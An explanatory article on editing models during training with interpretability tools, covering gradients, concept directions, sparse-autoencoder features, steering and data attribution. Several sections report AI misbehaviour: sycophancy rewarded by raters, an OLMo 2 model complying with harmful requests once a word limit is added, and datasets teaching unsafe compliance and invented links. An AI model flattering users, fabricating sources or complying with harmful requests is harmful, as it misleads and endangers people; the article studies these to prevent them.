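# Editing a model during training with interpretability tools: methods, checks and safety questions

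## What training changes in a model, and where a developer can intervene

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what a neural network represents and computes internally. For most of its history, researchers studied networks that had already been trained. Since about 2025, and in a few cases earlier, they have also used the same tools during training to change what a network learns. For example, a developer might want a language model to learn mathematics from a set of worked solutions without picking up their tone. A hospital might want an image classifier to recognise a collapsed lung rather than the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it.

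The most ambitious public version of the idea comes from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. Its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes ordinary training as guess-and-check: a developer picks data and an objective, trains, evaluates the result, changes the setup and trains again. The essay proposes instead to observe what a model is learning from each piece of data and intervene while it is still learning. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this approach, since its product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, advertises a platform called Silico for this purpose. A more reserved survey by researchers outside the company, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes a full loop in which a developer monitors some quantity during training, intervenes when it leaves a preset range, and then re-evaluates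 the model. The survey found published demonstrations of single steps, but no system that runs the whole loop at scale.

### One training step

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A large language model has billions of them, and they stay fixed when people use the model. Activations are the intermediate results that the network computes, layer by layer, between an input and an output. The same parameters produce different activations for a question about cats than for one about tax law.

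Nobody writes the parameters by hand. Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said on the podcast O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that models are "almost grown". What developers do write is the training procedure. Its central part is the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output lies from a target. For every parameter one can compute how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased a little, and the list of all these rates is the gradient. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so training moves the parameters the opposite way:

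new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient of the loss

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient by carrying the error backwards through the layers. Training repeats this step many times on different examples, and this process is called gradient descent.

A step taken on one example also changes the model's behaviour on others, because all examples share the same parameters. Barez and colleagues give the approximate size of the effect, which comes from a method called TracIn for tracing behaviour back to training data:

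change in loss on example B ≈ −η × (gradient on B · gradient on A)

A is the example used in the training step, and B is any other example. The dot is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the product is positive, training on A also improves the model on B. If it is negative, training on A makes the model worse on B, and if it is zero, the model's performance on B does not change, to this approximation.

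### The stages of training a language model

Language models go through several stages of training, each of which repeats this step with a different loss. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is large when the model assigns a low probability to the actual next token. Most of the model's knowledge and internal structure forms during pretraining.

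Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same kind of loss but trains the model on different data, a smaller set of prompts with answers the developer wants it to imitate.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. The model therefore learns from the differences between the two answers, which can include some that no annotator had in mind.

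In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually add a charge for drifting away from the starting model. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a paper with many Goodfire authors, write the quantity to maximise as

average reward − β × KL(current model, starting model)

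KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model. In the optimal model, each answer's probability is its probability under the starting model multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. When β is 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by e², or about 7.4. A small β therefore lets the reward change the model substantially, and the same multiplication applies to anything that earns reward, whether or not the developer meant to reward it.

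Post-training consists of the stages after pretraining. Goodfire expects most of the early benefit of its approach to come there, reasoning that by then the model already has representations for the interpretability tools to find.

### A model with two weights

The difficulty that all of this work tries to address already appears in a model small enough to train on paper. Suppose a model scores essays from two inputs, skill and style:

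output = w₁ × skill + w₂ × style

In every training case, skill, style and the target all equal 1. The loss is half the squared error, ½(output − 1)². Because both inputs are 1, both entries of the gradient equal w₁ + w₂ − 1.

Both weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.1. The output is 0, the gradient is (−1, −1), and the first step moves the weights to (0.1, 0.1). The output is now 0.2, the gradient is (−0.8, −0.8), and the second step moves the weights to (0.18, 0.18). The error shrinks by a fifth at each step, and the weights approach (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 1 and the loss is zero.

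Every pair of weights that adds up to 1, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.2), also gives an output of 1 and a loss of zero. A developer who wants a model that scores skill and ignores style needs (1, 0), but nothing in the training cases favours that pair.

The two sets of weights give different scores when an essay's style and skill differ. For example, an essay with skill 1 and style −1 should still score 1. The weights (1, 0) give 1, but the weights that gradient descent found give 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

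More training of the same kind would not help. The output on the reversed essay is w₁ − w₂, and every training step adds the same amount to both weights, so their difference never changes. The formula for the effect of one example on another gives the same result, because the gradient on a training case is a multiple of (1, 1), the gradient on the reversed essay is a multiple of (1, −1), and their dot product is zero. The starting weights determine the model's behaviour on the reversed essay. If they start at (0.6, 0), the same procedure on the same data ends at (0.8, 0.2), and the score for the reversed essay is 0.6 instead of 0.

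This situation is called underspecification, because the data do not determine which of several solutions training will return. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They illustrate this with a system of linear equations that has more unknowns than independent equations. The essay scorer is the smallest such case, with one equation and two unknowns. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures the degree of underspecification by counting the ways to fit the data that lead to different predictions on data from outside the training distribution.

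Large networks have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records several times each, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The versions scored alike on ordinary held-out data but differed on stress tests, which are designed to check particular behaviours. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a Goodfire paper by Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), gives a more recent example. The researchers built a training set of 2,066 bird pictures in which waterbirds always appear over water and landbirds always over land. An image model trained on it in the ordinary way got only 51.6% right on its worst combination of bird and background.

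D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the shortcut predicts better. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink can reflect information that a doctor had and the photograph lacks, so the model with the best score on such data would use it. Removing reliance on the ink therefore lowers accuracy on the training distribution, while removing reliance on style from the essay scorer does not, because (1, 0) fits perfectly.

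This greatly affects how hard an edit will be, and language models probably contain both situations. Sycophancy, or agreeing with users regardless of the facts, looks closer to the ink case. Human raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, so agreeing earns reward. In Bhalla and colleagues' terms, a reward that responds to several properties (correctness, formatting, agreement with the user) splits into a sum with one term for each, provided that the properties vary independently. That assumption is strong, since the properties often occur together in practice, but it makes the problem easier to see. The model receives only the total, so training promotes every property with a positive term.

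### Reading a concept inside a network

Unlike the essay scorer, a language model has no labelled input or separate weight for style, so a developer who wants to treat style separately must first find where the model represents it.

The activations at one layer form a vector, a list of perhaps thousands of numbers, and many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of such vectors. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains this with an imaginary network of three neurons (single units whose activations are each one number). If the network's activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) over many texts about cats, the line from the origin to that point is a candidate for its cat direction. Several methods can estimate such a direction, and their results do not always agree.

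A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a concept from a model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, measures how far the activations extend along one direction and classifies the concept as present when the value passes a threshold. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labelled examples, to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and label them afterwards based on the texts that activate them, often using another language model to read the texts.

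Steering uses a direction to change the model's behavior rather than to read its activations. While the network runs, the developer adds the direction to the activations or subtracts it from them, which makes the concept stronger or weaker in the output without changing the parameters.

Researchers work with directions because single neurons seemed to take part in many unrelated concepts, a view now in dispute. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated, from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of the units he counted have one main function. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, thought the work was solid but overstated in places, and reported a split between enthusiasts and interpretability researchers who thought it was merely fine. If Cammarata is right, concepts may become easier to find, though gradient descent would still set the weights.

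The same dictionary of features can describe an update as well as an activation. Goodfire's essay takes a text in which the model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. For each SAE feature, it computes the dot product of the feature's direction with the gradient at that layer, weighted by how active the feature is. The resulting list of what this text would promote includes arithmetic and pirate speech, but also features a developer might not anticipate, such as encouraging language and transitional phrases that begin with "So". Goodfire describes the calculation as somewhat hacky, and the list is best read as an illustration, because a decomposition of one gradient need not predict the combined effect of thousands of later steps.

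### Five places to intervene

Researchers classify the possible interventions differently. Bhalla and colleagues list the data, the input text, the activations and the reward. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) also lists data and inputs, along with training decisions and direct control over a model's components. Barez and colleagues treat control over gradients as a change to the architecture. If changes to the input text count as changes to the data, these lists together give five places to intervene.

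| Place | What the developer sets | What gradient descent still determines |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which examples, tokens and prompts the model trains on | All parameter values, and which of the remaining patterns the model uses |
| Activations | A direction to add, remove or block at chosen layers during training | How the parameters adapt, including whether the concept reappears in another form |
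| Gradients | Which parameters or directions a given example may update | The size of the permitted changes, and what they end up encoding |
| Reward or loss | An extra term, often computed from a probe, and its strength | The balance between that term and the task, and the internal route by which the loss falls |
| Weights | New values for chosen parameters | Nothing at the moment of the edit, and everything again if training resumes |

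Changing the data is the cleanest remedy when the right data exist. In the essay scorer, adding one training case with skill 1, style −1 and target 1 makes (1, 0) the only solution. Filtering would not help here, because style is 1 in every original case and the cases left would be just as uninformative. Filtering works better when the unwanted material is in identifiable documents. Barez and colleagues describe the Deep Ignorance project, whose researchers filtered text related to biological hazards out of the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models did not acquire the knowledge, and it was difficult to add through adversarial fine-tuning. Removing data can have side effects, though. The same survey cites an experiment in which deleting some people's personal information from the training data made the model memorise more of the personal information that remained.

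The developer could intervene on activations by setting the style signal to zero throughout training. The style weight then has no effect on the output, so its gradient is zero and it stays at 0 while the skill weight rises to 1. When the style signal is restored after training, it doesn't affect the output. Some methods do the opposite and add the unwanted concept during training, so that training pushes the parameters less toward producing it.

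Blocking the gradient of the style weight also gives (1, 0), but this can fail when another input carries the same information as style. Suppose the scorer has a third input, length, that equals style in every training case. With the style weight blocked at zero, gradient descent splits the weight equally between skill and length and ends at (0.5, 0, 0.5). If style and length then reverse together, the score is 0, as it was with no intervention. Goodfire warns that the same failure occurs in real networks, where simply projecting the pirate directions out of the gradient does not work because the model learns another way to express the concept. A large network has far more possible substitutes than this one extra input. Gradient routing, a method from 2024, avoids some of this problem by directing the updates for a concept into a chosen region of the network, which the developer can later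 switch off.

An addition to the loss takes the general form that Fel and colleagues use:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The penalty measures how far the model violates some rule about a concept, and λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task. In the essay scorer, a penalty on the style weight can select (1, 0). In a deep network, the penalty usually refers to a concept direction, which can change during training. Fel and colleagues used a penalty along one fixed direction to reduce a network's reliance on the background in their bird pictures, but the network learned to encode the background along a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. Updating the direction during training largely prevented this in their experiments.

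Only the last of the five places involves editing parameters directly. Suppose a developer takes the trained scorer at (0.5, 0.5) and sets the style weight to zero. The model no longer responds to style, but its output on the ordinary training cases drops to 0.5. If the developer resumes training to repair this, each step again adds the same amount to both weights. They end at (0.75, 0.25), which restores half of the old reliance on style.

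"Adjusting a model's parameters during training" therefore usually means adjusting them indirectly. A developer who edits the data, activations, gradients or loss changes the signal from which gradient descent computes the parameters, but does not choose their values. Blocking a gradient comes closest, since it holds a parameter at its current value, but the developer did not pick that value. Similarly, Goodfire calls it a misconception that the company plans to write neural networks by hand. Many different sets of parameters may satisfy the altered signal equally well, just as many satisfied the original. An edit of this kind can narrow the set of solutions that training might return, but the developer has to examine the trained model to find out which one it returned.

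## Finding the concept to act on

Most of these interventions need a target inside the network. A developer who wants to penalise flattery, or to block the gradient that teaches it, first has to decide which direction, feature or neuron represents flattery, and at which layer. If the choice is wrong, the intervention will act on something that only partly overlaps with the unwanted concept.

### From examples to a tested direction

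Finding the concept starts with two sets of examples that differ in the concept and, ideally, in nothing else. For flattery, these could be pairs of answers to the same question that match in content and length, but only one praises the user. Images can be matched more closely. In a bird experiment, Fel and colleagues placed each of 64 birds on both a water background and a land background, so that only the background changed within a pair. The procedure did not require knowing which birds were waterbirds.

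The developer then chooses a layer. An abstract concept may not have formed yet in the early layers, and an edit in the last layers has little remaining computation to influence. Developers often rely on judgement. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose layer 32 of Google's language model Gemma-2-9b because it lies in the second half of the network, where they expected steering to work. They then repeated the experiment at layer 17 to see whether the method also worked there. A more careful developer can estimate a direction at several layers and keep the one that does best in the tests below.

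The simplest estimate of the direction is the difference of means:

direction = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

Developers usually rescale the result to length 1, so that the strength of an edit can be set separately.

A direction that separates the two sets may have no effect on the model's behaviour, so the fourth step is a causal test. The developer steers the model by adding positive and negative multiples of the direction to its activations, and checks whether flattery rises and falls accordingly. Because a large enough push in any direction will change the output, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, compared their directions with 50 random ones that distorted the activations by the same amount. Even the random directions reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third, so the useful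 comparison is between the kinds of change that each direction produces.

Finally, the developer repeats the detection and steering tests on new data, preferably from a different source. A flattery direction estimated from customer-service chats could actually represent customer-service politeness. Jørgensen and Hansen cite earlier work in which a neuron's apparent meaning depended on the dataset used to examine it. Further training can also change the direction, so Fel and colleagues re-estimated theirs every 100 steps in the bird experiment.

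### Why a good detector can be a poor target

A linear probe may not give the right direction to act on. It is trained to find the direction that best separates the two sets, which often differs from the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the concept raises each of them by 1, a shift of (1, 1). Both activations also have independent, normally distributed noise, with variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The second activation is therefore a less reliable sign of the concept, and the best linear detector gives it less weight. This detector divides each shift by the variance of the noise, which gives the direction (1, 0.25). With equal numbers of examples with and without the concept, it classifies about 71% of them correctly, while a detector along (1, 1) classifies about 67% correctly.

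Now suppose the developer uses the detector's direction as the target and removes it, by subtracting from every activation vector its component along (1, 0.25). The part of the concept's shift that disappears is

(1 × 1 + 1 × 0.25) / (1² + 0.25²) × (1, 0.25) ≈ (1.18, 0.29)

After the edit, the remaining shift is (1, 1) − (1.18, 0.29) = (−0.18, 0.71). Its length is 0.73, down from 1.41, so about 51% of the shift remains. If the developer had removed the direction (1, 1) instead, none of it would remain.

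The original probe would not reveal the problem, because it reads the activations along the direction that the developer removed and so now performs at chance. Even a new probe trained on the edited activations gets only about 57% right, because what is left of the concept lies mostly in the noisy second activation. Later layers can still use what is left. For example, a later unit that computes −1 × the first activation + 4 × the second is unaffected by the edit, and its output rises by 3 whenever the concept appears. Noise hides this rise on any single input, but over many inputs the model's behaviour still depends on the concept.

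A detector can even give weight to an activation that the concept never changes. Suppose the first activation is the concept plus a disturbance, such as the length of the text, and the second is the disturbance alone. Subtracting the second from the first detects the concept perfectly, but steering along that direction would also change the second activation, even though the concept doesn't affect it. Jørgensen and Hansen take this point from a 2014 paper on brain imaging by Haufe and colleagues and apply it to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For each feature, an SAE has encoder weights, which determine when the feature is active, and decoder weights, which determine what it adds to the reconstructed activations. The encoder is the detector, so the decoder direction is the better candidate for an edit.

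The difference of means avoids this problem, but it includes everything that differs between the two sets. In the two-activation example, suppose that the examples with the concept are also longer, and that the extra length raises the second activation by another 2. The difference of means is then (1, 3), and removing it leaves about 45% of the concept's own shift, which is hardly better than the probe. According to Fel and colleagues, the method estimates the right direction when the concept produces a fixed shift and the examples control for other factors. Their bird pictures met these conditions well, and the difference of means worked better on them than the probes they tried.

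Some concepts have no single direction. Fel and colleagues point to research on concepts that occupy several dimensions or follow a curve through activation space. A linear probe may detect such a concept well even though changing it properly requires a nonlinear edit.

The table compares the four usual kinds of target.

| Target | What it requires | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
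| Linear probe | Labelled examples | The most accurate linear detection | Can point away from the shift that the concept causes |
| Difference of means | Closely matched examples | Estimates the shift itself, with nothing to train | Absorbs any other difference between the sets |
| SAE feature | A trained SAE and a label for the feature | Can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for | The label may not describe what the feature does |
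| Single neuron | A description of what the neuron responds to | Part of the network itself, with its own weights to edit | A concept may involve many neurons |

Distributed alignment search, a less common method, optimizes for causal effect from the start. It trains a direction so that swapping the activations along it between two inputs also swaps the corresponding part of the output. This takes more computation, and the developer has to specify in advance what the output should be after the swap.

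### Splitting a gradient into features

To use a probe or a difference of means, the developer has to name the concept beforehand. With SAE features, the developer can also start with a piece of training text and ask which concepts it would teach. Goodfire's calculation on the pirate maths text is an example.

The calculation works at one layer. As the model reads the text, it produces an activation vector for each token, and backpropagation gives a gradient for that vector, which measures how the loss would change if each activation rose slightly. The SAE approximates the same vector as a sum of features, each contributing its activation multiplied by its direction. Goodfire then computes for every feature:

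score = average over tokens of [feature's activation × (feature's direction · gradient)]

For example, suppose a pirate-speech feature has an activation of 2 on the first token of a two-token text and 0 on the second, and the dot products of its direction with the gradient are −0.3 and −0.5. Multiplying the activation by the dot product at each token gives −0.6 and 0, and the score is their average, −0.3. The negative sign means that a stronger pirate feature would lower the loss, so training on this text tends to strengthen it. The −0.6 term also means that deleting the feature's contribution at the first token would raise the loss there by approximately 0.6.

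Together, the labels and scores of all features list what the text promotes. Goodfire proposes letting someone choose from this list. A user could complain about the pirate talk in ordinary words, and a training algorithm would then discard the changes belonging to the features with pirate labels. Goodfire also imagines a language model making this choice for every training example, based on a written constitution. It acknowledges that the pirate case has simpler remedies, such as generating maths solutions without pirate speech.

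The second token in the example shows a limit of the method. The gradient towards the pirate feature was stronger there, but the feature was inactive, so its term was zero. The list can therefore include only features that are already active when the model reads the text, and it will miss anything that training would have to build from scratch. The formula also uses the gradient with respect to activations, whereas a training step changes parameters. Goodfire adds that the meaning of a model's components can change during training, which would make the labels inaccurate. A developer could check the list by training on the text and measuring whether the highest-ranked features became stronger.

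### Do feature labels name causes?

A list of this kind is only as reliable as its labels. The labels come from the texts that activate a feature most, so researchers usually check them by steering with the feature at one typical strength. Astral Codex Ten describes the disappointment that followed this approach's first successes. For example, a feature labeled "God" might also respond to vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God.

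Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, of Norway's Simula research institutes, tested what happens beyond that one typical strength. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, they examined a feature for which the texts that activated it most strongly suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", for statements such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Strengthening the feature should have kept that rate high or raised it. Adding 500 units of the feature's direction made the model write like a contemplative philosopher, and adding 1,000 units reduced the disclaimer rate to zero. These are large changes, since the activation vectors had an average length of about 1,577. A developer who trusted the label and strengthened the feature this much to get more disclaimers would have reduced them.

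This result needs some caution because, at 500 units, only a minority of the Qwen answers were fully coherent. A similar switch in Gemma-2-2B, from disclaimers to a collective "we", was coherent by every measure used, but a planned search through 50 Qwen features found no further coherent switch. Unexpected second effects may therefore be uncommon, or they may occur at strengths where the text has already broken down. The usual automatic checks can miss such a breakdown. In some cases they detected no degenerate text even though the variety of vocabulary had fallen to a third of its usual level.

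The same study raises another problem for anyone who edits features one at a time, because suppressing several together can cause damage that suppressing each one alone does not. Three features in Qwen seemed to control roughly the same philosophical content, and suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When the researchers suppressed all three together, the recipes and instructions became grammatical text full of placeholder words, although none of the features' labels mentioned anything needed for a tomato soup recipe. Their strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions of matched size.

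Jørgensen and Hansen, at the Technical University of Denmark, report more favourable results. They labelled SAE features without a language model, by looking for features whose activity matched the topic tags, such as baseball, that users had added to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They kept the 50 best matches for each forum and used them to steer a model on AxBench, a benchmark on which a language model rates the steered text for fluency, following the instruction and including the intended concept. The AxBench paper had concluded in 2025 that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. With the new labels, features from several forums came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. Asking for the topic in the prompt still worked better overall.

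Jørgensen and Hansen found the labels "surprisingly causal". Their selection method includes a step that checks in advance whether a feature affects the output, but steering worked nearly as well without it. Correlation with the tags was therefore enough to find features that could produce the topic. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature, while the original benchmark used one value for all, so better labels may not explain all of the improvement.

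The two studies are compatible. Baseball is a topic with a clear vocabulary, and Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features that best matched human tags. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined a manner of speaking, which is closer to the flattery or deception that a safety-minded developer would want to edit. Their features affected behaviour, but the labels described only part of the effect. A label is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about a feature, and a developer should test the feature at several strengths and on unrelated tasks before training on it. Labels may also vary between SAEs, since Jørgensen and Hansen cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

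### Cammarata's claim about single neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because many neurons looked polysemantic, meaning each responded to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons because they rarely occur together. If this explanation is mostly wrong, developers could work with the network's own neurons, without a second network to separate the concepts.

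Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) argues that this view is mostly wrong. The essay, which he labels informal and a working hypothesis, returns to a well-known neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image model, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote presented the neuron as a mixture of unrelated concepts, but he now argues that it detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the essay was revised on 30 October and now states that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their shared feature.

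Cammarata calls the general pattern, in which a neuron learns one thing and then extends to related things, recursive generalization. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" comes to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". He also attributes InceptionV1's many unreadable neurons to its design. He had earlier found almost no last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret, but he judged 99–100% of them easy to interpret in versions with later architectural improvements and the same size and training data.

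His preliminary figure of roughly 90% for Qwen3-32B counts "neuron poles". A pole appears to be one sign of a neuron's activation, since positive and negative values may mean different things. As thezvi quotes the essay, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The audits sort neurons by whether someone can find a unifying description, and AI agents do much of the searching. One neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text, which turned out to contain more "pr" words when decoded and translated.

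In a November companion paper from the same company, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. They have AI agents write the descriptions and then evaluate them with several tests. The detection and simulation tests check whether a description predicts when a neuron fires and how strongly. In another test, the tester constructs new inputs for the neuron. They also compare neurons with random directions, which is important because a resourceful agent might find a plausible description for almost anything. Predicting when a neuron fires does not establish what would happen if a developer edited it, so the neuron needs the same steering tests as an SAE feature.

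The strongest objections concern what counts as one job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. A broad enough description can unite almost any set of inputs, so the share of readable neurons rises as the auditor accepts broader descriptions. This also complicates comparisons with earlier results. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and thezvi warns against reading 1.7% and 90% as a like-for-like improvement. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. The sampling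 error is only about four percentage points, but the tools changed between the two counts, and the standard for success may have changed too.

Even an accurate count would leave many neurons unexplained. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so 30% of them is about 92,000. Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that understanding some of what each neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless could contribute to something dangerous in combination with another. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports harsher assessments from two researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of AxBench, called the essay little more than a hunch and said it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

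The argument from superposition to readable neurons also has a gap. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an earlier post on the Alignment Forum, lists ways in which neurons can mix concepts even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. Suppose a network with two neurons represents one concept along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). The two directions are perpendicular, so the concepts do not interfere, but both neurons respond to both concepts. Disproving superposition would not rule out this kind of mixing, so the neuron-by-neuron evidence matters more than the theory.

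Some of the most enthusiastic praise came from OpenAI employees. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had recently held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. The praise may still be right, but it is weaker evidence than a replication by a group with no stake in Goodfire would be.

The claim would matter most to a developer choosing a target if it holds for the neurons behind a particular behaviour. Cammarata himself treats "deception" as only a useful starting point and expects deceptive behaviour to arise from smaller components that researchers have yet to examine. A developer who wanted to train against deception would still have to find the neurons involved, work out how they combine, and test by steering whether changing them changes the model's behaviour.

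## Keeping an unwanted lesson out of supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO) both use a dataset that exists before training starts. A developer who has found a concept direction can therefore use it to search the data for examples that teach an unwanted lesson, and change them. Other methods leave the data unchanged and alter the model's activations or gradients during training.

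### Tracing a behaviour to its training examples

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studies a harmful behaviour that arose in OLMo 2 without anyone planting it. OLMo 2 is a family of language models whose developer, AllenAI, publishes the training data and intermediate versions. After supervised fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model refused nearly all harmful requests. After DPO, it still refused them in their plain form, but it sometimes complied when the user added a harmless formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Across 120 such prompts, with 100 answers to each, about 7.6% of the answers were harmful, though the rate varied greatly between prompts. In an example from Goodfire's blog version of the study, the request was for a message spreading false information about a competitor. The model wrote it in 95% of attempts with the word limit and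 never without it.

The DPO dataset contains 378,341 pairs of answers. Its makers collected answers from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. They used the best answer as the accepted one and drew the rejected one at random from the rest. In some pairs about harmful requests, the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused.

To find these pairs, Xiao and Aranguri described the behaviour and each training pair as directions in the activations of the model from before DPO:

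behaviour direction = average activation on the harmful answer − average activation on the refusal

pair direction = average activation on the accepted answer − average activation on the rejected answer

To find the behaviour direction, the researchers generated 8,000 prompts and kept the 150 on which the model complied only after DPO, and only with a formatting instruction. They averaged the directions from these 150 prompts at layer 20 to make their probe. To test whether the direction causes the behaviour, they added twice the probe to the earlier model's activations. Harmful answers rose from 0% to 29% on prompts with a formatting instruction and barely changed on prompts without one.

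They then scored every training pair by its cosine similarity with the probe, which is the dot product of the two directions after rescaling both to length 1. The highest score was 0.59. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in that pair reverses its direction, so its score becomes −0.59 and training on it now pushes the model to refuse, whereas removing the pair only stops it from pushing the model to comply.

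The researchers removed or swapped the highest-ranked pairs and repeated the DPO stage. They compared the probe with random selection, with a gradient-based method called LESS, and with a language model that rated how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after each intervention. With the original data, it was 7.63%.

| Ranking method | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
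|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradient (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing 30,000 pairs with the probe, about 8% of the dataset, reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping the same number reduced it by 78%. When only 3,000 pairs were removed, the judge and the gradient method both reduced the behaviour more than the probe did. Removing 3,000 pairs with the judge worked almost as well as removing 30,000 with the probe.

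The random row is also a reason for caution about small differences. Removing random pairs should have little systematic effect, yet the results range from 6.67% to 8.18%. That range is twice the gap between the probe and the judge at 30,000 removals. The published error margins cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. Swapping 30,000 random pairs reduced harmful answers by about a third, so some of the benefit of swapping may come from weakening the preference signal in general.

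Removal barely changed scores on school mathematics and instruction following. Swapping 30,000 pairs lowered the mathematics score from 72.5% to 68.2% and raised refusals of safe requests from 6.8% to 11.2%.

Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. These figures leave out the cost of building the probe, which involves testing 8,000 prompts on two models, with and without a formatting instruction. With 100 answers for each combination, that requires 3.2 million answers. LESS also depends on this preparation because it used the same 150 selected prompts, but the judge does not.

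Dropping every pair that contained an answer from any of four source models, chosen because they were over-represented among the top-ranked pairs, worked even better. With a variant of the probe that compares each pair with all 150 directions separately, harmful answers fell to 1.17%. The mathematics score did not fall, even though this filter would remove more than a third of the dataset if the 20 source models had contributed equally. Each ranking method picked a different set of four models, and dropping any of these sets reduced the behaviour by more than half, so the result does not show that four particular models were responsible.

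All of this requires knowing the behaviour in advance. Xiao and Aranguri also clustered the similarities between random prompts and random training pairs, and the paper credits this with revealing the behaviour. Goodfire's more careful blog version attributes the original discovery to the recurring format of the prompts and does not claim that clustering alone would have found the behaviour again.

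### Auditing the data before training

Bhalla and colleagues tried to predict what a dataset would teach before running DPO on it. They used Dolci, an open dataset for post-training language models, and the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For each pair of answers, they recorded which features were more active on the chosen answer than on the rejected one. They then grouped the pairs by the topics of their answers and looked for features that were more strongly associated with chosen answers within a group than in the rest of the dataset. They needed this comparison because chosen answers may be longer, which would make many features look preferred in every group.

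The researchers' predictions for groups of features across the dataset explained 90% of the variation in how much those features changed during DPO. Predictions tied to a particular kind of prompt explained 58%, partly because such prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data. The audit suggested that Dolci would teach models to comply with unsafe requests, and safety tests before and after DPO confirmed this. The audit also pointed to narrower problems, such as flattering users who ask about speculative physics and adding links, almost all of them invented, to answers on sensitive topics.

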